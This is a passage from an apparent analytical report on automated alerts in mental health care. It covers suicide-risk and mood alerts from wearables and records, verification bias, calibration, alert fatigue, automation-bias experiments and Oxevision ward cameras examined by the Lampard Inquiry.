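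The questionnaire misses people who hide their symptoms, as many of Knorr and Ammerman's participants did. *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice* (Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which up to three quarters of people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts at their last health care visit. If half of the clinic's 14 true cases gave reassuring answers, the questionnaire would confirm only six. Passive monitoring is supposed to help with exactly these patients, and a rule that cancels the alert whenever they say they are fine loses that advantage.

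A better rule is that a low score lowers the urgency of an alert but doesn't delete it. If the sensor data stay abnormal for several more days, a reviewer who knows the patient can look at both the score and the data. Clinics can also give people less reason to hide their problems. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, an analysis of TikTok posts, found that the most prominent reason was to avoid hospital. It suggests that the clinician and patient should agree before a crisis on when admission would be necessary.

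### Severity tiers and repeated alerts

Severity tiers, such as the urgent and emergent levels in the Rhythms trial, match the response to the evidence. In a net benefit calculation, each response has its own threshold probability, p. The tiers work only if the questions used to assign them are accurate. Epperson and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 76% for the suicide scale that Rhythms used. Applied to 14 true and 67 false alerts about suicidal behaviour, that scale would keep about nine of the true alerts and 16 of the false ones.

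Repeat alerts need separate rules, because a patient who stays ill could otherwise trigger the same alert every day. Rhythms sent an urgent alert for severe anxiety only if the previous score was below the severe range. A patient who scored 16, 17 and 16 would trigger one alert instead of three. But a patient who went from 15 to 21, the maximum, would trigger no second alert despite much worse anxiety. The depression rule was safer, since a severe score triggered an alert whenever it was higher than the last one. Every "yes" to the suicide questions triggered an alert, even if the patient had answered "yes" before.

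Both score rules stop producing alerts when someone's illness stays severe but unchanged. This is reasonable if the first alert led to treatment, but dangerous if nobody reached the patient. A clinic can avoid the problem by attaching repeat alerts to the open case instead of discarding them, and by setting a date on which the alert returns if nobody has closed it.

### Closing an alert

Acknowledging an alert shows only that someone has seen it. Closing it requires a finding, and "dismissed" is too vague to be one. The reviewer could choose from a short list:

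| Finding | How to count it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment confirms the alert | Correct | The clinician records their own findings and arranges care |
| Assessment finds the patient well | False alarm | The reviewer tells the patient and closes the alert |
| The change is real but has another cause | Depends on what the alert claimed | The reviewer notes the cause, such as travel or flu |
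| The sensor or software failed | False alarm | Technical staff look for other patients with the same fault |
| The team is already treating the problem | Redundant | The reviewer links the alert to the existing case |
| Nobody could reach the patient | Unknown | The alert stays open until a senior clinician reviews it |

The last row matters for the statistics as well as for safety, because staff often fail to reach the patient. If clinics count alerts for patients they can't reach as false, the software looks worse than it is. If they exclude these alerts, the remaining ones may not be representative.

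Knorr and Ammerman kept a simple log that a clinic could copy. For each alert, they recorded whether the team tried to call or text the person, when it did so, the result, and any further step, such as a safety plan. They distinguished people who did not reply from those who replied but were unavailable or unwilling to talk. They also asked for the person's location at the start of a conversation in case of an emergency, and promised to delete it afterwards. A clinic's log should also include the alert's exact wording, the software version, the data that triggered the alert, and the reviewer's reason for the finding.

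Patients also need to hear the result. One Rhythms participant disliked being told that a provider might or might not call and wanted something more definite, and others complained of getting no immediate feedback. After a false alarm, the reviewer can explain what the watch recorded, what the software inferred, why the reviewer disagrees and what will stay on file. An explanation such as "Your sleep dropped for four nights, and you've told me about the new baby" is easier to accept than a notice that an algorithm has withdrawn a diagnosis of mania.

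The safest way to handle an unconfirmed label is to keep it out of the diagnosis list. The health server can store alerts in a separate log, worded as "software detected reduced sleep" rather than "manic episode", and only a clinician who has assessed the patient should be able to enter a diagnosis. The log has to keep false alarms because they are evidence of how often the software is wrong, but staff who open the patient's chart for another reason don't need to see them.

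If a wrong label gets into the record, a clinician should mark it as an error, give the reason and the date, and send the correction to everyone who received the original. Correcting it in one place is not enough, because other software may already have used it. The Vanderbilt model draws on five years of diagnoses and prescriptions, so a mistaken entry could affect a patient's suicide-risk score for five years. Such entries are not rare. When the Vanderbilt team earlier checked 5,543 charts against an older coding system, only 58% of the coded suicide attempts were real, though the figure was above 90% under the newer codes.

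### Missed episodes and retraining

A clinic that checks only the people its software flags won't find the episodes the software misses. In the clinic of 1,000, reviewers would find 14 real episodes among the 81 alerts and none elsewhere, so the software would appear to have a sensitivity of 100% when the true figure is 70%. Statisticians call this verification bias. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* states that accuracy estimates are generally biased when the first result determines who gets the second test and the analysis ignores this.

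Ta and colleagues calculated "perceived precision" for their veterans, the share of detections that the wearer confirmed. This measure can reveal false alarms but not missed episodes. The veterans could also report moments of stress themselves, which would reveal some missed episodes, but only those they noticed and recorded.

The remedy is to check a random sample of people who had no alert. The clinic has 919 of them each week, including the six with missed episodes. If staff checked 50 a week, they would find about 17 missed episodes in a year. Scaling that up to everyone without an alert gives an estimate of roughly 310 missed episodes a year. The plausible range is 180 to 500, which would put the software's sensitivity between about 59% and 80%.

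The check needs more than a questionnaire. With a specificity of 88%, the PHQ-9 would wrongly flag about six of the 50 people sampled each week, while the sample would contain a real episode only about once in three weeks. Staff would have to interview those who scored high, plus a few who scored low in case they were hiding symptoms. Six or seven interviews a week would add to the staff's workload, but without them the service could not reliably estimate how many episodes it misses.

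Retraining can make the problem worse. Suppose reviewers tend to dismiss alerts about patients with personality disorder because they're "always like that". If developers retrain the software with every dismissed alert labelled as false, it will learn to stop flagging those patients. Reviewers will then see fewer alerts about them, and nobody will collect the evidence that could show the dismissals were wrong. Developers should train on the results of assessments, leave out alerts that nobody verified, and include the random sample. A second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's decision can also recheck some dismissed alerts.

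Successful treatment can make a correct alert look false. A model retrained on many records of flagged patients who came to no harm could wrongly learn that such patients are safe. Walsh and colleagues propose including preventive care in future models, so that the software can distinguish a patient who was never in danger from one who got help. This requires a reliable record of what staff did after each alert, which is another reason not to close alerts with one click.

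### Changes over time and between groups

Software can pass every test and still be wrong a few months later. In the first five months at Vanderbilt, the model's probabilities did not match the actual rate of suicide attempts. The team used data from those months to fit a correction that converts each raw probability into one closer to the observed rate, and the match improved over the next five months. This kind of correction doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so it can't fix poor rankings.

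Calibration matters because a threshold such as 5% is meaningless if patients the software puts at 5% risk are really at 1%. In Vanderbilt settings that did not screen every patient for suicide risk, the highest-risk group had predicted risks of 2% to 24%, but only 0.45% of those predictions were followed by an attempt. Either those predictions had not been corrected, or the correction worked poorly for the patients most likely to trigger an alert.

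Software updates to phones and wearables can also change the number of alerts. The Madrid app takes its step counts and sleep measurements from Apple's or Google's health software. If either company changes how it detects sleep, every patient with that kind of phone could suddenly appear to sleep differently, and the first sign might be a jump in alerts. If alerts were independent, the clinic's 81 a week would normally vary by about nine in either direction, so after a week with 115, staff should check for recent updates before calling patients. A similar fall should prompt the same check, though nobody is likely to complain about it.

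There is little evidence on whether health services do any of this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many calls for clear ownership, feedback channels and rules for retiring a model, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire models in routine use.

An average can also hide a group of patients who get far more than their share of false alarms. In the group that Walsh and colleagues' model rated highest-risk, there was one suicide attempt for every 256 men, 323 women, 176 Black patients and 373 White patients. Alerts about Black patients would therefore have been correct about twice as often as alerts about White patients. The model may have underestimated their risk, so that only those in the most danger reached the top group, or attempts may have been more common among Black patients. Only 18 Black patients in the whole study attempted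 suicide, so chance may also explain much of the difference.

To compare how often well people in different groups get false alarms, a clinic has to divide the number of false alerts in each group by the number of well people in it. This measure can disagree with the share of alerts that are correct, because that share will be smaller in a group where episodes are rarer, even if the error rates are the same. A clinic should report both measures, along with missed episodes from the random sample.

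Recent trials of phones and wearables are too small or too uniform to show whether some groups get more false alarms than others. Of the 104 people in the Rhythms trial, 84 were White and one was Black. The software required an iPhone, and owning an Android phone was the most common reason people failed to qualify. The trial therefore provides no evidence on false alarms among Android users, whose incomes and phone sensors may differ from those of iPhone users. Even a clinic with 1,000 patients may have only 50 from a particular minority, and about three of them would get a false alert in an average week. If night shifts set off the software every week for three more people in that group, its false alert rate would nearly double. With groups this small, the clinic will learn more from reading individual cases than from comparing percentages.

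## Alert fatigue and over-reliance

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many alerts, most of them unhelpful. A reviewer who dismisses an alert about a patient's poor sleep without reading it, because it is the fortieth that day, is showing a sign of alert fatigue. A reviewer who dismisses the same alert because she knows the patient has a new baby is not, but the health server stores the same click for both.

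Reviewers can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which the clinician does nothing because the software gave no prompt. For example, a nurse may be making an error of omission by telling a worried mother that her son must be well because his watch has sent no alert.

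People sometimes defer to a machine they don't trust. *Show me the evidence* (2026) mentions a wish to avoid responsibility as one possible reason. That motive could be strong in mental health care. Bentley and colleagues ran ten focus groups on suicide-risk alerts with staff at a Boston hospital, and liability came up in all ten. Many participants feared blame if they decided against admitting a flagged patient who then attempted suicide. That fear gives clinicians a reason to act on alerts they think are wrong, regardless of who would be legally responsible.

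Reasoned disagreement with an alert differs from alert fatigue and over-reliance because the reviewer has looked at the evidence and can explain the decision. That explanation may still be mistaken, and a careless dismissal may turn out to be right.

### What a dismissal rate can show

*When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which physicians overrode more than 90% of alerts. Whether this reflects fatigue depends on how many of the alerts deserved attention. In the clinic of 1,000 people, 67 of the 81 weekly alerts are false, so a reviewer who never made a mistake would dismiss 83% of the alerts.

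The table compares three imaginary reviewers in that clinic. The careful reviewer correctly judges 90% of true alerts and 90% of false ones. The fatigued reviewer dismisses the same number of alerts at random.

| Reviewer | Correct alerts accepted (of 14) | False alerts accepted (of 67) | Share of all alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | About 13 | About 7 | 76% |
| Fatigued | About 3 | About 16 | 76% |
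| Accepts everything | 14 | 67 | 0% |

A careful reviewer and a fatigued one can dismiss the same share of alerts, even when the careful one finds four times as many real episodes. A clinic can tell them apart by blindly rechecking dismissed alerts and comparing how often each reviewer dismisses correct alerts with how often that reviewer dismisses false ones. If the two rates are about the same, the reviewer's decisions add nothing to the software's.

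The dismissal rate for suicide-risk alerts should be even higher if accepting one means believing that the patient will attempt suicide, because most such forecasts are wrong. But many of these alerts only prompt the clinician to ask the patient a few questions. A clinician who doubts the forecast can still ask them, so a low response rate to these alerts is more worrying.

### Why reviewers stop responding

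Researchers and clinicians offer several explanations for alert fatigue. One is habituation, in which people react less to a message the more often they see it, even when the message is useful. Another is workload, since a reviewer with too many patients has to skip something. A reviewer may also learn from repeated false alarms that the alerts are seldom worth reading. These causes would leave different patterns in a clinic's alert log.

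| Cause | Pattern in the log | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Responses decline as a reviewer sees the same message more often, even on quiet days, and recover after a break or a change in its appearance | Interrupting people for fewer kinds of message |
| Workload | Responses decline on busy days and late in a shift, and recover when work is light | More reviewers, or fewer alerts for each |
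| Learned distrust | Responses decline after a run of false alarms, mainly for the type of alert that was wrong, and recover after correct ones | More accurate alerts |

*Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (Blecker, Pandya and colleagues, 2019) quotes a hospital doctor who said that with so many alerts, "I just barely breeze right through it and just hit dismiss." In Bentley and colleagues' Boston focus groups, 21 of the 40 participants said they got too many automated alerts from the medical record, and 14 received more than 20 a week. Participants in seven of the ten groups worried about alert fatigue or about becoming desensitised to suicide alerts. The hospital had not yet introduced the suicide alert system, so this was a prediction based on other alerts.

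*Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that research on automation often attributes disuse, the neglect of a useful aid, to false alarms. Some distrust is reasonable if a reviewer finds that five in six alerts are false. That distrust becomes harmful when it spreads to more reliable alerts on the same screen, such as a patient's own report of a suicide plan.

Ordinary logs may not be enough to show whether reviewers fail to respond to alerts because of workload or distrust. If a clinic lowers its alert threshold, reviewers get more alerts and a larger share of them are false, so workload and distrust rise together. The clinic could separate the two causes by sending fewer alerts to a randomly chosen group of reviewers for a few weeks, with the same mix of true and false ones. If those reviewers then responded to a larger share of their alerts, workload would be the likelier cause.

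### The Vanderbilt trial

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of two ways of presenting a suicide-risk alert. The alerts came from the record-based model that Vanderbilt University Medical Center had earlier tested silently, not from a wearable.

The trial ran for six months from August 2022 in outpatient neurology clinics. Not all of these clinics screened every patient for suicide risk, although some of their patients, such as those with Huntington's disease, are at higher risk. When a patient checked in, the model estimated the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the record system randomly assigned the appointment to one of two alerts.

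The interruptive alert opened a window on the clinician's screen and showed an icon in the patient's summary panel. The icon stayed if the clinician closed the window. The passive alert was the icon alone, with the words "elevated suicide risk score", and the clinician had to hover over it to open the same window. In either version, the clinician could record a decision to assess the patient with a standard suicide scale or another method.

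The model flagged 596 of 7,732 appointments (8%), involving 561 patients. Seventy-one clinicians took part. For comparison, the team also searched the notes of patients with similar predicted risk from the same months a year earlier, when there were no alerts.

| | Interruptive alert | Passive icon | Year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician chose to assess risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | No alert to respond to |
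| Assessment documented | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

After adjusting for differences between clinicians, the odds that a clinician decided to assess were 17.7 times as high with the interruptive alert (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 48.8). The wide interval leaves the size of the increase uncertain, but the evidence that the odds increased is clear.

Clinicians in the interruptive group chose to assess 121 times, but only 63 of those choices led to an assessment documented in the notes. Some clinicians may have asked about suicide, heard nothing concerning and not recorded it. Others may have meant to ask and forgotten, or clicked "assess" as an easy way to close the window. A dismissal rate would miss the fatigue in that last group because they would appear to comply. Clinicians documented 11 of the 12 assessments they chose to make after seeing the icon, perhaps because someone who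 opens an alert voluntarily already intends to act on it.

Going by the notes, the interruptive alert produced about one extra assessment for every five or six times it opened. That seems worth a few seconds' interruption, provided the assessments are useful.

Surprisingly, clinicians documented fewer assessments with the passive icon than they had the year before with no alert. The way assessments were counted may explain this. All the documented assessments in the trial followed a decision that the clinician had recorded through the alert, so the totals may omit assessments by clinicians who never opened it. Automation bias is another possible explanation. Because the system randomised appointments, the same neurologist could see both versions of the alert and might have begun to treat the absence of a window as a sign that the patient was safe.

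Clinicians may also have overlooked the icon. Blecker and colleagues watched 12 hospital staff, mostly doctors and nurse practitioners, use interruptive and passive versions of an alert about heart failure medication. Seven did not quickly notice the passive version, including four who had already used the interruptive one. But staff found the interruptive alert annoying because it stopped them in the middle of another task. Some wanted to close it for themselves but leave it open for a colleague responsible for the decision.

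One resident suggested a passive alert that becomes interruptive if nobody has reviewed it by the end of the day. This would suit a service that monitors patients at home. Routine alerts could wait in a list, each with a deadline, and only a missed deadline or a possible emergency would interrupt a reviewer. Without deadlines, alerts in a list can go unanswered, and evidence on ward cameras links unanswered alerts to patients' deaths.

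### Nineteen predicted attempts and none recorded

The average predicted risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days was 3.4% for the 267 patients in the interruptive group and 3.3% for the 294 in the passive group. If those predictions were accurate, about 19 of the 561 patients would have attempted suicide in that period (267 × 0.034 + 294 × 0.033 = 18.8). Walsh and colleagues found no documented suicide attempts, suicidal thoughts, psychiatric admissions or emergency visits related to mental illness in those 30 days.

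Chance is not a credible explanation. If attempts were independent and 18.8 were expected, the probability of seeing none would be about one in 150 million.

Prevention can't explain much of the gap either. The passive group accounted for about ten of the expected attempts, and clinicians chose to assess risk at only 4% of that group's appointments. The model's predictions should already account for any attempts that ordinary treatment prevented, because it was trained on the records of patients who were also receiving ordinary treatment.

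Incomplete records probably explain part of why the team found no suicide attempts. The team searched only Vanderbilt's own records, which might omit attempts that another hospital treated or that patients never reported. The search also found no record of suicidal thoughts among the 561 supposedly high-risk patients, which suggests that the records were incomplete. But even if they captured only half of all attempts, the team should have found about nine, and the chance of finding none would be roughly one in 12,000.

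The most likely main cause is poor calibration. No attempts were documented among 561 people, so the underlying rate of documented attempts was probably below about 0.5%, less than a sixth of the average prediction. The silent test had also suggested poor calibration, since attempts followed only 0.45% of the highest-risk predictions in settings without universal screening. At that rate, about 2.5 attempts would be expected in the trial, with an 8% chance of finding none.

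The trial's main result holds despite the poor calibration, because the comparison between the two alerts doesn't depend on the patients' true risk. But the poor calibration made the alerts less useful. A neurologist who reads a 3% risk as three chances in 100 misjudges the patient's risk, and most of the extra assessments went to people in little danger.

The trial therefore shows that an interruptive alert changed what clinicians did, but it can't show whether the alert prevented suicide attempts, because neither group had any and the trial was far too small to detect a difference. Suppose that 0.45% of flagged patients attempt suicide within 30 days and that the alert prevents 17% of those attempts, the effect that Ross and colleagues assumed for follow-up calls. A trial would need about 110,000 flagged patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect. The neurology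 clinics flagged about 1,200 appointments a year, so they would need more than 180 years to fill both groups.

The trial also cannot show whether clinicians would tire of the alert. Clinicians saw an average of only about four interruptive alerts each in six months. The alert was new, neurologists had helped design it, and the team had promoted it through seminars and emails. Reviewers in the clinic of 1,000 would get 81 alerts a week. A fair test of fatigue there would have to follow the same reviewers for a year or more and report their monthly response rate.

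### When the machine is wrong

Researchers can measure automation bias by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice and seeing how many follow it. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, did this with 220 American clinicians, 195 of them in psychiatry. Each chose an antidepressant for 17 written cases, five without advice and 12 with it. The researchers wrote the advice themselves, made a third of it wrong, and presented it all as machine-learning output. Five specialists had rated every drug for every patient as good (1), fair (0.5) or poor (0), and the clinicians' scores are averages of the ratings for the drugs they chose.

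| Advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Wrong, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong, with an uninformative explanation | 0.311 |
| Wrong, with details from the patient's history | 0.262 |
| Wrong, with prescribing rules | 0.327 |

Together, the wrong recommendations lowered clinicians' average score to 0.299. Correct ones made no statistically significant difference. The recommendations alone would have scored 0.667, so clinicians ignored much good advice and were still misled by bad advice. Their confidence barely changed, so asking reviewers how sure they are is unlikely to reveal the problem.

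The low score without advice suggests that the specialists' standard was strict, or that several drugs were defensible for the same patient. Jacobs and colleagues also told participants that each recommendation came from a different model, so participants couldn't learn how often any one model was wrong. A reviewer who uses the same software every day could learn this.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested a decision closer to what an alert reviewer might face. The researchers gave 438 clinicians summaries of calls to an imaginary crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and varied the men's race and religion at random. The clinicians had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to choose the police only if they thought the man might become violent.

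Without advice, clinicians treated Black and White men similarly, and Muslim men similarly to men whose religion the summary didn't mention. Some clinicians received advice from a language model deliberately biased to recommend the police more often for Black and Muslim men. When the advice was an instruction, such as to call the police, clinicians' odds of calling them were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for White men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men with no stated religion. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, neither difference appeared.

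The wording of an alert may therefore matter as much as its accuracy, which is another reason to report reduced sleep rather than a manic episode. However, a real crisis is much more complex than a written summary with only two possible responses, since the clinician could also ring the patient.

### How much people follow wrong advice

More recent experiments, mostly outside psychiatry, give very different estimates of over-reliance. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors saw a wrong diagnostic suggestion in 51 consultations and gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of them (57%). In other consultations, the software ran in the background without showing its output. Its suggestion was wrong in 47 of these, and doctors made the same mistake in 19 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant, so some or even most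 of the apparent over-reliance may have been errors that doctors and software both tend to make.

Many studies don't compare clinicians' decisions with and without the software. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, clinicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations even though they trusted these less than the correct ones. It's hard to say how much of this the software caused without knowing what the clinicians would have decided alone.

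The strongest effect comes from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists were accurate 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A monitoring service that starts with a run of correct alerts could produce the same misplaced trust.

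Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by contrast, relied too little on the decision support software. They kept their own correct answer 86% of the time when the software was wrong, but switched to the software's correct answer only 10% of the time when they were wrong.

Psychiatrists may share some of that scepticism. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023) asked 83 psychiatrists and trainees to rate summaries and treatment recommendations for an imaginary patient with depression. Everyone saw the same material, but half believed it came from AI and half believed a psychiatrist had written it. The AI label lowered ratings of the summaries whether they were right or wrong, but of the recommendations only when they were right. The study measured opinions, not treatment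 decisions, and Jacobs and colleagues found that clinicians can rate wrong advice as less useful and still be misled by it.

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found that psychologists were more willing to accept AI advice on triage when it matched their own judgement. If alert reviewers behave the same way, they will accept alerts about patients they were already worried about and dismiss surprising alerts, which are the main reason for having the software.

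Following wrong advice can make it seem right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective in them. Similarly, a reviewer who believes a false alert for depression may call the patient more often, hear more about bad days and conclude that the alert was correct.

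These results don't support a single rate of automation bias. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse. Alert reviewers may be especially vulnerable to automation bias. A dermatologist can examine the same picture as the software, but a reviewer at a monitoring centre who has never met the patient may have little to go on except the software's inference.

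### Showing reasons

Participants in all ten Boston focus groups wanted to see which factors had raised a patient's risk score. Such explanations can help a clinician choose what to ask about, but they don't reliably protect against wrong advice. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians scored lowest when wrong advice came with details from the patient's history. The difference from wrong advice without an explanation was small enough to be chance, so the experiment found no benefit from explanations but didn't establish that they did harm.

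Longer explanations may not solve over-reliance. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased output made language models less helpful to physicians, and showing more of the models' reasoning did not correct this. Kim and colleagues gave 420 American primary care doctors either a shorter or a longer description of an imaginary AI tool that advised on an antidepressant prescription or a referral for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The longer description did not change the doctors' confidence in their decisions or their view of the tool's effectiveness.

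According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the machine's answer easier than working it out alone. For a sleep alert, that would mean showing the last month of sleep data, the hours when the patient wasn't wearing the watch, and a button to call the patient. A list of the model's most influential variables would be much harder to check.

Rejecting an alert should take about as much work as accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If a reviewer can accept an alert with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, some will accept alerts they doubt. Making alerts easier to reject than to accept would encourage careless dismissals.

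### Deciding before seeing the alert

*Trusting the Tool* reports that a group of methods called cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance. One of these methods is to ask people to commit to an answer before they see the software's. This also produces a record of how often the software changes their minds.

In *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency* (Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2026), 22 physicians chose antidepressants for three imaginary patients, then saw predicted benefits and side effects in one of three formats. They changed their choice in 16% of cases when experts had fixed the importance of each outcome, 26% when they saw only the probabilities, and 33% when they could set the importance themselves. These were only three, five and six changed choices. The study had no right answers, so it can't show whether the changes were improvements.

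The physicians' own accounts of the software's influence were less reliable than the record. Between 36% and 59% said the software had changed their choice, depending on the format. Some initial choices were missing from the record, but the gap between the record and the physicians' accounts is large enough to suggest that a clinic shouldn't rely on reviewers' memories of how much an alert influenced them.

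People who record their own judgment before seeing the software's can become reluctant to change it. The dermatologists had also given their own answer first, and they rarely changed it even when they were wrong. This approach is also harder to use with alerts, because receiving one already tells the reviewer that the software has detected a possible problem.

A clinic could avoid this by showing the reviewer a patient's recent data and notes without saying whether the software had flagged them. The same list could include the 50 patients without alerts whom staff would check each week for missed episodes. The reviewer would then judge 131 cases instead of 81 before seeing the software's conclusions. That is a lot of extra work, so the clinic might do it for one week every few months. It should never hide alerts for possible emergencies, because that would cause delay.

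### Fewer alerts and planted cases

Sending fewer alerts is the obvious way to reduce fatigue, but it means missing more episodes. The Vanderbilt model interrupted clinicians at only about 4% of appointments. Software can also give no answer when it is uncertain, which researchers call selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found less harm from automation bias overall but more false negatives. This is a reason for a monitoring service to display "not enough information", because a reviewer who sees a blank screen may assume that the patient is well.

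Warnings about the software's error rate require fewer resources. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that such warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias. The participants were 175 students classifying tissue images for an invented disease, so the result may not apply to experienced clinicians. A monitoring service could print "about one in six of these alerts is correct" on each alert. That would discourage blind acceptance, but it might also give a tired reviewer an excuse to dismiss every alert.

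Planted test cases could measure both alert fatigue and over-reliance. The clinic would take old alerts whose outcomes it knows, remove identifying details and mix them with the live ones. It would then check whether reviewers dismiss alerts about real episodes or accept convincing false alarms. The system would have to reveal each test as soon as the reviewer made a decision, before anyone acted on it.

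About one test of each kind a week would give 50 real episodes and 50 false alarms a year. If reviewers dismissed ten of the 50 real episodes, the clinic could estimate that they miss 20%, with a plausible range of 11% to 33%. This estimate is precise enough to reveal a serious problem across the team but not to compare individual reviewers. The tests add to the workload, and reviewers who know about them may wonder whether a strange but genuine alert is a test. The experiments with wrong advice show that planted errors can expose over-reliance in a study, but a clinic would still need to find out whether they make reviewers more careful with real patients.

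## Camera alerts on English psychiatric wards

The fullest public record of mental health staff working with continuous automated alerts is about Oxevision, a bedroom camera system that its maker now calls LIO. Most of that record comes from the Lampard Inquiry, which is investigating more than 2,000 deaths under mental health services in Essex between 2000 and 2023. The inquiry has taken evidence about the cameras from Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust (EPUT), the trust at the centre of its work, and from the manufacturer, six other trusts, campaigners, bereaved families, a nursing expert and two statisticians.

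Oxevision tracks a patient's movement and location and can measure pulse and breathing. Unlike MHDeep, it doesn't infer a diagnosis. Staff are close enough to check on the patient in person.

### What the staff see

Elspeth Devanney, a director of nursing at Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust, described the equipment to the Lampard Inquiry on 21 July 2026. An infrared camera sits high in the corner of each bedroom. The system shows each bedroom as a square on a monitor in the ward office and on tablets that staff carry. The square is green when someone is in the room.

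BBC News' *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units* reports that the system sends an alert to these screens when it detects signs of distress or abnormal activity. Staff can then view up to 15 seconds of clear video of the room. Trusts' written procedures treat the alerts and video as an addition to ordinary checks. For example, a Lampard Inquiry summary records that North East London NHS Foundation Trust (NELFT) told staff to keep following its observation policy and to regard Oxevision as a "safety net" between the required checks.

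Staff can also mute or reset an alert, but the patient may still be in danger. A safe procedure would therefore let staff clear an alert only after someone has seen the patient.

Measuring pulse and breathing is a separate task. A member of staff stands outside the bedroom with a tablet, selects the room and opens the clear video. They check that the patient is still and that the coloured blobs on the screen are all on the patient's body, then record the two readings. Counsel to the inquiry gave the working range as 50 to 130 heartbeats and 8 to 39 breaths a minute. The system can't measure a pulse of 45 or 140, although a patient with either may need help urgently.

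Devanney also confirmed that changes in pulse or breathing do not trigger an automatic alert. The software tracks both continuously and can show trends, but she said these are not medically accurate unless staff take a reading at the door. Staff who know that Oxevision measures breathing and sends alerts could easily assume that it would warn them if a patient's breathing slowed, and so leave the patient unchecked.

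### The inquests

Elise Sebastian, 16, died in April 2021 after staff found her unresponsive in her room at Colchester's St Aubyn Centre, where she should have been receiving one-to-one care. Her inquest heard that staff had muted the Oxevision alerts and left her alone for 28 minutes, according to BBC News' *Trust admits 'possible' misuse of monitoring system*. The coroner also heard that EPUT had since changed the alert system.

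One-to-one care should have meant that someone was with her throughout, so the camera was at most a backup, but both protections failed at the same time. The muted alert alone can't show whether the cause was alert fatigue, too few staff, poor training or a decision that the alerts were unnecessary while she had one-to-one care.

Oxevision also featured in the inquests on Michael Nolan and Morgan-Rose Hart, who both died in 2022. BBC News does not report response times for those two cases or whether staff muted or missed an alert, so its coverage does not establish a pattern across the three deaths.

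Zephan Trent, EPUT's executive director for strategy, transformation and digital, answered questions about all three inquests in October 2025. Nicholas Griffin KC, the inquiry's chief counsel, asked whether there was a danger of "alarm fatigue", in which staff turn off or ignore alerts. Trent said the trust had mechanisms to make staff follow its policies, "but they clearly did not prevent these tragic events", and accepted that the trust should have done better. His admission concerns compliance and leaves open whether the number of alerts made compliance difficult. A trust could investigate this by counting alerts per shift and measuring how long staff took to reach the room.

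Trent also accepted that there was "a real possibility" of staff misusing the video. They could have watched a patient continuously by repeatedly refreshing the 15-second view. The Lampard Inquiry's *Transcript of Hearing 14 October 2025* (2025) shows that Trent has overall accountability for information risk at the trust. A time limit that staff can restart at will does little to protect privacy unless someone checks how often they restart it.

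### Do the cameras replace human checks?

Critics of Oxevision argue that staff who have a camera visit patients less and are wrongly reassured when there is no alert. Part of the basis for this argument comes from Jill Archibald, a consultant mental health nurse whom the Lampard Inquiry instructed as an expert. She told the inquiry on 22 July 2026 that observation shows where a patient was at a given time, while engagement shows how the patient is. Engagement means helping patients to eat if they aren't eating, and comforting them if they are in distress. Archibald regards both observation and engagement as essential, but a camera can do only some of the observation.

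Archibald has worked on a ward with this kind of camera since 2023. For her report, she also studied 14 deaths, using case summaries, families' statements, EPUT's investigations and information from coroners. These cases can show how observation goes wrong but not how often, because they include only people who died. Her instructions also covered observation and engagement generally, not just cameras.

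Every trust policy described to the inquiry rejects substituting cameras for staff observations, but the financial case for the cameras depends on that substitution. When Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys planned its pilot in 2019, the business case listed fewer enhanced observations and lower spending on agency and temporary staff among the expected savings. The document names the manufacturer as a co-author.

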